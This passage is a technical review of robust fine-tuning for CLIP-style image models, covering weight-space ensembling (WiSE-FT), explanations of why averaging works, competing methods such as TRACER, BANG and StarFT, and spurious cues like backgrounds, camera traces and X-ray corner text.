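Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy can also reduce accuracy under distribution shift. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy on the shifts by 8. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods that use only one learning rate per method therefore call for caution, since the choice of rate can matter as much as the choice of method.

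The researchers then took the model trained at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, one of the least robust, and averaged it with its starting weights. The averages were as good as or better than any model they got by changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the stopping point. Searching over mixtures also took much less computation, because trying another one requires no training.

### The mixing coefficient

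Let θ₀ be the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. Weight-space ensembling runs a single network whose every weight is a mixture of the two:

wse(x, α) = f(x, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁), with α between 0 and 1

The averaged model is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. At α = 0.4, it had the same ImageNet accuracy as the fine-tuned model, 86.2%, but scored 77.3% on the shifts, compared with the fine-tuned model's 68.6%. Because ImageNet accuracy is equal, this 8.7-point gap doesn't depend on a baseline or on the choice of robustness measure.

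Accuracy on the shifts peaked at 77.4% with α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaked at 87.1% with α between 0.6 and 0.7. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy would give 75% to 76% on the shifts, still better than either the starting model or the fine-tuned one. The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

They also tried the method on other models. ALIGN and BASIC-L are Google models trained, like CLIP, on images and captions. ViT-H was trained on JFT's labelled images, and they gave it a zero-shot head by matching JFT classes to ImageNet classes by hand. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy across the five shifts.

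| Model | Zero-shot | Fully fine-tuned | Averaged half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% / 58.1% | 81.3% / 53.8% | 81.7% / 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% / 74.6% | 88.2% / 75.0% | 86.3% / 78.4% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on JFT | 72.9% / 65.3% | 85.4% / 69.8% | 82.9% / 72.1% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% / 84.1% | 87.5% / 76.3% | 87.9% / 83.4% |

Averaging helped ALIGN, ViT-H and BASIC-L less clearly than ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on the shifts for ALIGN or ViT-H, and averaging their fine-tuned and starting weights equally lowered ImageNet accuracy by about two points. For BASIC-L, averaging recovered most of the eight points that fine-tuning had lost on the shifts, but accuracy there stayed slightly below the zero-shot model's.

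### Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2

The figures below combine Wortsman's accuracies with the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2. Neither paper reports these figures, and a line fitted to a different set of ordinary models would change them somewhat.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, expected | ImageNet-V2, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
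| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 64.7% | 70.5% | +5.8 |
| Head fine-tuned, features frozen | 85.2% | 75.5% | 75.8% | +0.3 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.8% | −0.1 |
| Averaged half and half | 86.8% | 77.7% | 79.5% | +1.8 |

By this measure, fine-tuning removed all of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2 and averaging restored less than a third of it, although the averaged model was the most accurate of the four. Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, since an accurate model has less room above the line. A shortfall remains after Andreassen and colleagues' correction for this. With the correction, the zero-shot model closes 49% of the gap between the line and equal accuracy on both tests, and the averaged model closes 20%.

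The zero-shot figure may be too high, because much of zero-shot CLIP's advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a second in-distribution test. Fine-tuning also did less harm on ImageNet-V2 than on any other shift. Averaging has a clearer benefit on ImageNet-A, where it raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 14.5 points.

### Why the average of two networks works at all

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as r(x) + r(−x), where r(z) = max(z, 0). Its units have input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives a second network with input weights −1 and 1 that computes the same function. The average of the two networks has input weights 0 and 0, so it outputs 0 for every x.

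Large networks trained from different random weights have many units that are in the same position but have different roles, and averaging the networks' weights gives a model that does no better than an untrained one. Two copies of the same pretrained network probably avoid this problem because each unit starts in the same role in both copies, and fine-tuning with a small learning rate changes the roles only slightly.

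Wortsman and colleagues tested the line between θ₀ and θ₁ directly. On ImageNet and all five shifts, at every α they tried,

Acc((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) ≥ (1 − α) · Acc(θ₀) + α · Acc(θ₁)

The right-hand side is the accuracy expected from choosing one of the two models at random for each image, with weighted odds. With equal odds, that gives 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts. The averaged network scored 86.8% and 76.9%. So accuracy does not dip along the path, and in the middle it is higher than at either end.

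Juneja and colleagues found loss barriers between BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on the same data, meaning that loss rose along the straight line between the models' weights. These barriers were between pairs of fine-tuned models, though, not between a fine-tuned model and its starting weights.

If only the head changes, the question does not arise. Both models then have the same features g(x), and the scores are linear in the head:

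g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁

Averaging the heads is therefore identical to averaging the two models' scores. On ViT-L/14 with α = 0.5, this gave 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% on the shifts, where the fine-tuned head alone scored three points lower. The averaging involves no nonlinear layers, so any explanation of the gain must also cover this simple case.

Keeping a running average of the weights during fine-tuning can amount to the same procedure. Suppose the average μ starts at θ₀ and after each step becomes βμ + (1 − β)θ_t. After T steps,

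μ_T = β^T θ₀ + (1 − β^T) · (a weighted average of the weights reached during training)

Keeping an exponential moving average of the weights during fine-tuning is weight-space ensembling with α = 1 − β^T, where β is the decay rate and T is the number of steps. Over 25,000 steps, the starting weights keep a share of 78% with β = 0.99999 and 8% with β = 0.9999. In the ViT-B/16 experiments, these running averages were the only alternative that matched the WiSE-FT curve.

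### Explanation by confidence

Wortsman and colleagues suggest that each model is more confident on the data it handles better. They measure confidence by the margin, the difference between a model's two highest scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a lemon scores of 5 for "lemon" and 1 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. The average is 3.5 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", which matches the zero-shot model's answer because its margin is larger.

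In a check on the fine-tuned head, the fine-tuned model had larger margins than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but smaller margins under distribution shift. When the two models disagreed, the averaged model matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shift except ImageNet-V2.

This is convincing for the head but carries over poorly to models whose features have changed. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 classified only 37% of ImageNet-A correctly, while its average confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, was above 70%. The zero-shot model's confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

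On ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, the average did worse than the better of the two models on images that exactly one of them classified correctly. Averaging should do especially well on such images if the correct model is usually the more confident one, but the fine-tuned model was overconfident and outweighed the zero-shot model even when it was wrong. All of the gain from averaging on these two sets therefore came from other images.

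Results on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, are also hard to explain by confidence. The zero-shot CLIP model had a macro F1 of only 15.5% at new camera locations, while the fine-tuned model reached 39.9%. Averaging the two models' weights equally raised this to 46.1%, and raised the score at familiar locations from 52.1% to 55.8%. A model as weak as the zero-shot one can't be adding much knowledge of unfamiliar scenes. Moving back towards the starting weights may instead have undone some overfitting.

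### Explanation by different shortcuts

The average also gets some images right that both models get wrong. Lin and colleagues found a substantial number of these on every shift. Images that both models get right and the average gets wrong made up only about 0.5% of each test set.

Their explanation is that the two models rely on different shortcuts. Suppose that in the training data dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Both models use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. Both then receive a photo of a brown dog on grass.

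| Scores | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 2 | 3 | 0 | Cow |
| Model using shape and fur | 2 | 0 | 3 | Camel |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Dog |

Shape adds 2 to "dog" in both models, so averaging doesn't change it. Each model's shortcut adds 3 to a different wrong class, so averaging halves it to 1.5. If shape adds c and each shortcut adds s, both models are wrong when s is greater than c, but their average is right as long as s is less than 2c. If each shortcut added 5, the average scores would be (2, 2.5, 2.5), and the averaged model would also be wrong.

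For averaging to correct an image that both models get wrong, the models must also choose different wrong classes. For a dog with dotted fur on grass, both shortcuts favour "cow", so averaging doesn't help. When there are only two classes, two wrong models must choose the same one, so averaging their scores can never correct the error. This limit applies to many tests of shortcuts, including the usual one of birds on land and water, because they have exactly two classes.

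Lin and colleagues worked out the effect in a model with three classes. Two networks each use two core features and three shortcuts, and they share none of these features. Under the shift, each shortcut has a 90% chance of being replaced by a shortcut for a class drawn at random from the three. A single network can fail when none of its three shortcuts points to the right class. The pair has four core features and six shortcuts, so it can fail only if at least four of the six shortcuts point to the same wrong class. In simulations, accuracy was 86.6% for one network and 97.4% for the average.

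They then tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of each patch perfectly predicted the digit. At test time, each patch had an 80% chance of being given a random colour. Two networks trained from different starting weights scored 48.6% and 49.3% on this test, and averaging their outputs gave 55.3%. Averaging 16 networks gave about 65%. When all 32 patches had the same colour, so that there was only one shortcut to learn, averaging gave no gain. This is good evidence that variety among shortcuts can produce the effect, but the experiment averaged the outputs of small networks trained from scratch. For CLIP, the evidence that the two models rely on different cues is weaker and consists mainly of heat maps showing which image regions each model used.

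The theory may also explain why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. In a two-layer model, a feature that only one network uses gets a weight of 1 either way. A feature that both use gets a weight of 2 when outputs are averaged but 4 when weights are averaged, because it appears in both layers of both networks. If the networks share mostly core features, weight averaging gives those features more relative weight. In one simulation, where the networks shared four core features and one shortcut, averaging weights gave 99.9% accuracy and averaging outputs 98.9%. If they shared mostly shortcuts, weight averaging would do worse than output averaging.

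Under this explanation, overconfidence also matters, because shortcuts cancel only when the two models' scores are of similar size. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 with two standard methods that discourage extreme confidence, label smoothing (training towards slightly uncertain labels) and Mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels), then averaged as before. This method, which they call BANG, raised average accuracy on the five shifts from 63.0% to 64.9% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. Because the gain might have come from a better fine-tuned model, they also tried dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging. That nearly matched BANG, which suggests that the gain comes from a better balance between the two models.

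### Other ways of staying near the starting weights

Several other methods use the pretrained model to restrain fine-tuning. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares many of them on CLIP ViT-B/16, but not WiSE-FT. The table's last two rows are averages of the accuracies that Lin and colleagues list for the same four shifts (all but ObjectNet). Training settings differ between the two studies, so differences of about a point between their results mean little.

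| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| Penalty on distance from the start | 82.9% | 57.3% |
| LP-FT | 82.1% | 59.4% |
| Distillation from the starting model | 82.1% | 59.6% |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 60.6% |
| Model Stock | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| TRACER | 82.8% | 65.5% |
| WiSE-FT, half and half | 81.7% | 64.4% |
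| BANG | 81.6% | 66.5% |

**Penalty on distance.** Adding λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss looks like the obvious alternative to averaging, but it gained only 0.2 points on the shifts. The linear analysis by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues suggests a reason. Take one direction in the input space, and let s be the summed squares of the fine-tuning data along it. If the best weight for the new task is w\* and the starting weight is w₀, the penalised solution is

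w = (s · w\* + λ · w₀) / (s + λ)

With λ = 1, a direction with s = 100 moves 99% of the way to the new solution, and one with s = 0.01 moves 1% of the way. The penalty therefore has almost no effect in the directions where fine-tuning changes the model most, whereas averaging moves the weights back by the same fraction in every direction. The penalty in this comparison may also have been too weak, since it didn't change ImageNet accuracy. But Wortsman and colleagues tried a wide range of penalty strengths, and none matched the accuracy of averaging.

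**Distillation.** Here the fine-tuned model also trains to match the outputs of the starting model. In the same linear analysis, let P be the projection onto the directions that the fine-tuning images span, and W\* the best solution for the new task within them. Ordinary fine-tuning ends at W₀(I − P) + W\*, so averaging it with W₀ gives

W₀(I − αP) + αW\*

In a linear model, distillation with strength λ ends at exactly this average, with α = 1/(1 + λ), so averaging half and half is the same as distilling with λ = 1. In practice, distillation scored about five points lower on the shifts than WiSE-FT. The choice of λ may explain some of that gap, but the gap also suggests that linear models miss part of what makes averaging work in deep networks.

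FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's original objective of matching images to captions, using captions written from the class names, instead of training a classifier. It scored 3.5 points higher than full fine-tuning on the distribution shifts, with the same ImageNet accuracy. But a batch often contains several images of the same class, and the objective then pushes an image away from captions that describe it correctly.

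A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings, and may not include the pretrained weights. Because the models share a starting point, averaging them usually works for the same reason that WiSE-FT does. Model Stock, which like WiSE-FT combines fine-tuned and pretrained weights, had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table but scored three points below TRACER on the distribution shifts.

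**R-Adapter.** Averaging requires two full copies of a model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, avoid this by freezing CLIP and training small added matrices, called adapters, which amount to 13% of the size of its encoders. An adapter A placed after a frozen layer W turns the layer's output XW into XW(A + I), where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the adapter by α then gives

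W(αA + I) = α · W(A + I) + (1 − α) · W

which is the average of the adapted layer and the original one. One stored model and one number therefore replace two models. R-Adapter also switches adapters off at random during training and uses a running average of their weights, so the final model is an average in three different senses.

TRACER combines CLIP's objective with distillation. The distillation targets come from a weighted average of all the model's weights so far in training, with the start and end of training counting most. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues designed this average as an alternative to the usual running average, which stays so close to the current model that it soon stops limiting how much that model changes. With TRACER, similarity to the pretrained features, measured by CKA, stayed above 0.97 in every layer, while full fine-tuning changed the deeper layers considerably.

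The theory behind TRACER does not explain its results. In the linear analysis, both TRACER and ordinary fine-tuning converge to the best solution for the new task within the directions that the data span, and keep the starting weights in all other directions. TRACER's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning must therefore come from stopping before convergence or from the nonlinear parts of the network.

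Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the methods differed more. They pretrained a model on handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on a set in which 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 95% of those from 5 to 9 were blue. Full fine-tuning reached 98.5% on the new task, but accuracy on the original digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%. That accuracy fell by 13.6 points with the penalty, 1.8 with distillation from the starting model, and 0.1 with a changing teacher like TRACER's. The experiment measures forgetting, but all of the methods learned the colour task, and the results do not show whether any of them relied less on colour there.

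The newer methods score only slightly higher than plain averaging. TRACER beats WiSE-FT by about one point in both columns of the table. BANG, which applies WiSE-FT to a better-calibrated fine-tuned model, scores one point higher than TRACER on the shifts and one point lower on ImageNet.

### Whether the method carries over to language models

Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Their method needs a starting model that can already attempt the task with the same weights. This rules out BERT with a new random head, because averaging would mix in the untrained head. A language model that answers by generating text meets the condition because fine-tuning adds no head, and so does the gap-filling version of RoBERTa that Utama and colleagues tested before and after fine-tuning on sentence inference.

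The second requirement is a path without a barrier between the two models, and success on images is weak evidence that language models meet it. Juneja and colleagues found barriers between models that used different shortcuts. If Lin's explanation holds, those are exactly the models one would want to average. A test on text would have to measure accuracy along the path on both ordinary data and a challenge set such as HANS.

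### Where the robustness is stored

WiSE-FT gets the gain on ImageNet without the loss on the shifts. Moving 40% of the way from the zero-shot weights to the fine-tuned weights gives the whole ImageNet gain, and accuracy on the shifts is then higher than with either set of weights. Moving the rest of the way mostly lowers accuracy on the shifts.

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones could restore robustness even if fine-tuning had erased it completely, because the average includes the original weights. A robust average therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still contains the lost robustness. Showing that would require recovering it from the fine-tuned weights alone, for example by refitting the classification head.

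The result also does not show whether the robustness lies in the features or the head, because accuracy and effective robustness lead to different conclusions. Training only the head lowered accuracy on the shifts by less than a point, and changing the encoder lowered it by four more, which suggests that the robustness lies in the features. But training only the head also removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which suggests that it lies in the head.

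Averaging also can't show whether fine-tuning reduces robustness by making the model forget what it learned in pretraining or by teaching it new shortcuts, because moving the weights back towards the start reverses both. If Lin and colleagues are right, the averaged model relies on more shortcuts than either parent, each with less influence, and part of its robustness comes from combining the two sets of weights and is present in neither alone. The averaged model would then do well when many cues fail independently, as on the natural shifts here, and badly when one cue that both models use fails. Such cues include any shortcut that CLIP already had before fine-tuning.

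## Shortcuts that pretrained models already have

Fine-tuning can only erode robustness that the pretrained model had. CLIP's accuracy on sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes suggests that it was quite robust. But researchers designed those test sets with ImageNet models in mind, and CLIP may do well on them because the shortcuts it learned from web data are different. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a test set built from CLIP's own errors.

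### Polar bears on grass

The CounterAnimal test set uses photographs from iNaturalist, a site for posting wildlife sightings. The researchers took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal, discarded the poor ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand with 14 categories such as snow, grass and sky. They then ran a CLIP model zero-shot on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. The model was a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned web images.

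They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs on the background with the highest accuracy formed the "easy" group, and those on the background with the lowest formed the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

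That model was bound to do badly, because the researchers selected the photographs by its failures. The results for other models are more informative.

| Model and pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to build the set) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
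| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard photographs. Larger models dropped less, but more pretraining data made little difference by itself. A ViT-B/16 dropped 20.9 points after pretraining on LAION-400M and 20.0 after pretraining on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. Better-filtered data helped more, and the same architecture dropped only 14.4 points after pretraining on it.

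ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same architecture, which seems to reverse the usual ranking. However, the ranking changes again in an appendix that repeats the procedure with photographs chosen using ImageNet models' failures.

| Drop in points | Set built from CLIP's failures | Set built from ImageNet models' failures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 23.5 | 19.8 |
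| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

ImageNet-trained models and CLIP models each look more robust on the test built from the other's mistakes, so these tests don't show which kind of training gives more robustness to backgrounds. Some of the drop that all the models share is probably not due to shortcuts, since an animal in a tree is harder to see than one in the sky.

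Wang and colleagues also checked whether the easy backgrounds are more common on the web. They searched LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to LAION-400M, for each animal and counted the backgrounds in the top 100 results. Among the clear photographs of polar bears, 17 showed snow and one showed grass. Most other animals followed the same pattern. One exception was the Arctic fox, which appeared on snow in 23 images and on grass in 26, yet the model used to build the set was 41 points less accurate on grass. So background frequency is only part of the explanation.

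Other tests show zero-shot CLIP relying on an image's background. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports about 42% accuracy on photographs of spiders on beaches when the options were "spider" and "crab". But *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to images that show only a class's usual surroundings or the objects that usually appear with it. CLIP did worse than those classifiers on ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and on images containing text.

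### Why captions don't separate the animal from the background

One might expect captions to help, since a caption names the animal and usually ignores the grass. Wang and colleagues analysed a linear version of CLIP to show why this isn't enough. Each image has an animal signal with average strength 1 and noise σ, and a background signal with average strength μ and noise σ_s. The background matches the animal in a share p of the training pairs. After training, the animal and the background contribute to the prediction in proportion to

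A = 1 + σ² and B = 2μp − 1

With S = √(A²σ² + B²σ_s²) and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, and ignoring terms that vanish as the dataset grows, the results are

error when the background conflicts with the animal ≥ 1 − Φ((A − B)/S)

accuracy when the background matches the animal ≥ Φ((A + B)/S)

If σ = 1, σ_s = 0.5 and μ = 2, and the background almost always matches the animal in training (p close to 1), then A = 2, B = 3 and S = 2.5. The model gets at least 97.7% of matching images right (Φ(2) = 0.977) and at least 65.5% of conflicting images wrong (1 − Φ(−0.4) = 0.655). It makes these errors because the word "cow" accompanies both cows and grass in training, which pulls the features of both towards the word. The theorem covers only nearly perfect correlations, and real CLIP models did much better on CounterAnimal than this example suggests.

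The researchers also tested the idea in fine-tuning. They built a dataset of nine object classes in which 80% of each class's training images shared a background colour, then fine-tuned CLIP models on it with CLIP's own objective of matching images to captions. Some captions named only the object and others also named the colour. Neither kind of caption gave any real gain in robustness over ordinary full fine-tuning with a new head. FLYP uses the same objective, so its advantage on the natural shifts of ImageNet doesn't seem to extend to a shortcut in the fine-tuning data.

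### Traces of the camera

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studied cues that, unlike backgrounds, people can't see. Cameras, lens settings, resizing and JPEG compression leave faint patterns in an image's pixels, and pretrained image encoders pick these up. The researchers suspected that this happens because the patterns correlate with what the image shows. For example, in Re-LAION-2B, a set of captioned web images, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

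One test trains a linear classifier on the frozen features to predict, for example, the camera's maker, which shows whether the features contain that information. A second test checks whether the information affects recognition. The encoder has to match a phone photograph to a digital camera picture of the same subject, among pictures of other subjects. In one version the other pictures also come from phones, and in another they don't. If the results differ, the camera is interfering with recognition. A similar test for compression gives the test image the same JPEG setting as either the right class or the wrong ones.

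The researchers first compared models pretrained on ImageNet with those pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They measured the association between JPEG settings and image classes in each dataset with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. The models pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about processing and cameras, and this information interfered more with recognition.

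Those two datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also controlled the association directly. They recompressed all of ImageNet's training images with 22 JPEG settings, assigned one setting to each class, and varied the share of images that received their class's setting. The remaining images got a random one. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version:

- With no association, a classifier could barely predict the JPEG setting from the features.
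- As the association grew, that prediction became easier, and so did predicting the camera's maker and aperture, although the researchers had changed only the compression.
- With a strong association, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell, while accuracy rose on test images that had the same pairing of classes and settings as the training set.

The last result is good evidence that the networks used the compression as a shortcut.

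For captions, the researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images from Re-LAION-2B, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 (a random sample) and 0.396 between caption topics and camera settings. They trained a ResNet-50 with CLIP's objective on each. The camera interfered most with the model trained on the strongest association, which also had the worst recognition. There was no clear pattern in how easily a classifier could predict the camera from the features, so models can encode about the same amount of information about a cue but rely on it to different degrees in their predictions.

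Training with colour changes, blurring and greyscale images made the models much less sensitive to these traces. In models that were already pretrained, including CLIP, adding one linear layer trained to hide the JPEG setting also reduced sensitivity to other traces. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning could increase or decrease reliance on the camera. For example, if a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, that machine's trace would predict severe illness, and a head fitted to those scans could use the trace information already present in the features.

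### Text in the corner of an X-ray

Hospitals often print text in the corner of an X-ray, and a model can use it to identify the hospital instead of analyzing the lungs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, followed this cue through fine-tuning. Attention heads are components of a transformer that give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. They examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and found one that concentrated on corner text.

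An X-ray counted as affected if the head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre, which was true of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays (61.5%). Painting over the text with realistic tissue raised attention to the lungs by 52% on average in the affected images and left it about the same in the others, so the head seems to respond to the text.

| Training | X-rays affected | Of the original 123, still affected |
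|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 61.5% | 123 |
| Last two layers and head fine-tuned | 61.0% | 122 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 62.5% | 121 |

Fine-tuning therefore neither created the behaviour nor removed it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that full fine-tuning may entrench it, but the rise from 61.5% to 62.5% is a difference of two images, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. They also used a small learning rate, reduced by a further 15% at each layer towards the input, which would help to preserve a head in the middle of the network.

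It is less clear that this head acts as a shortcut that changes the diagnosis. The researchers switched it off in a model already fine-tuned on X-rays, and the prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. It's also possible that the diagnoses hardly depend on the text. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would help settle this, but their inpainting test measured attention instead.

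### Cues inside and outside the range of the fine-tuning data

In their logistic regression, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the starting weights matter only outside the range of the fine-tuning data. They therefore predicted that pretraining would help deep networks with out-of-support distribution shifts but not with in-support ones. In an out-of-support shift, the test data contain something new, such as photographs taken at night. In an in-support shift, every test input could have come from the training source, but the proportions differ, as when most training cats are indoors and most test cats are outdoors.

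Their tint experiments and two others fit this prediction. Pretrained models did almost no better than models trained from scratch when the common and rare classes swapped frequencies at test time, which is an in-support shift, but did much better when the test images were upside down.

The researchers also compared how 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 78 models trained on it from scratch handled natural shifts. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, but none had more than 1.8 points of it on ImageNet-V2, even though the largest had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

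To see whether the same distinction explains this, they divided each OOD test set into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that could not. A classifier trained to tell the two sources apart gives the probability that an image x came from ImageNet, and the ratio of the two densities follows from Bayes' rule:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] · [p(shift) / p(ref)]

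An image counted as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the other test set. If the two sources are equally common, such an image has less than a one-in-six chance of being from ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the rest. On ImageNet-V2 they had very little on either group, perhaps because its images are harder than ImageNet's but not unfamiliar.

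The distinction is blurry in practice. When 90% of the training images carried their class's tint, pretrained models showed some effective robustness to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that they were nearly out-of-support, and that pretraining helped the models learn from those few. Rare counterexamples play a similar role in sentence inference.

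If pretraining and debiasing fix different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. On the FMoW satellite images, the researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model and then refitted its head on data weighted equally across regions. The combination was more robust than either step alone, and the two steps corrected mostly different images. Pretraining also complemented debiasing in their hair-colour experiment, where training on 64 portraits removed the shortcut. The portraits showed only women, but pretrained models extended what they learned to men better than models trained from scratch did, so pretraining made up for the portraits' lack of variety.

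### Describing the shortcut in words

In the hair-colour experiment, someone had to know which cue to remove from the images. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) instead try to prevent the model from learning shortcuts by describing them in captions. (They are not the Kim and Jeong who developed R-Adapter.) They ask a language model which misleading cues image classifiers tend to use, and it lists backgrounds, textures and resolution, with examples such as "mountains", "rough" and "blurred".

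StarFT fine-tunes CLIP with the same objective as FLYP and adds a penalty. For each training image, it takes captions of the other classes in the batch and attaches a cue, as in "a photo of a cat in the mountains". It then compares how strongly the image matches each of these captions in the fine-tuned model and in the zero-shot model:

q_ij = exp(x_i · s_j / τ) / Σ exp(x_i · s_k / τ), summed over captions k of other classes

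L = L_FLYP + λ · average of KL(q̃_i ‖ q_i)

Here x_i is the image's vector, s_j is the vector of a caption that mentions a cue, and τ is a constant. The probabilities q̃ come from the zero-shot model, and KL measures how far q has moved from them. If fine-tuning starts to associate mountains with certain classes, the matches change and the penalty grows. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and declines during training.

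Waterbirds is a set of images made by pasting cut-out birds onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Fine-tuning on ImageNet with FLYP lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.9 points for landbirds over water and by 4.4 for waterbirds over land, while accuracy rose slightly for birds on their usual backgrounds.

| CLIP, tested on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
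|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 87.1% | 25.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.6% | 27.1% |
| FLYP | 87.2% | 21.5% |
| CaRot (FLYP's objective with distillation) | 89.5% | 27.1% |
| StarFT | 90.1% | 40.2% |

StarFT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points without training on any of its images, but the resulting 40.2% is still worse than guessing between two classes. The gain is also larger than the method's rationale predicts, because a penalty that keeps the matches close to those of the zero-shot model should at best preserve that model's 25.9%. Part of the improvement must therefore have another source, perhaps the better bird recognition that comes from training on ImageNet. With a ViT-B/16, StarFT also reached 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.4% on four of its OOD test sets, which measure natural shifts. That average is about the same as WiSE-FT's.

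The zero-shot figure varies widely between studies. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land, and was more accurate on landbirds over either background. The gap between 70.1% and 25.9% probably comes from differences in captions and model size, since a small change in the captions can change the predicted class of many borderline birds.

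### The robustness that fine-tuning could erode

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the images with the misleading tint, starting from its zero-shot head and varying the training settings. CLIP had not learned to associate these tints with ImageNet's classes in pretraining, so it was robust to them at the start. With a low learning rate or few epochs, the fine-tuned model kept much of its effective robustness, but with the settings that gave the highest in-distribution accuracy, it kept almost none. The lightly trained models were generally less accurate even on images where the tint was misleading, so the loss is clear in effective robustness but not in accuracy.

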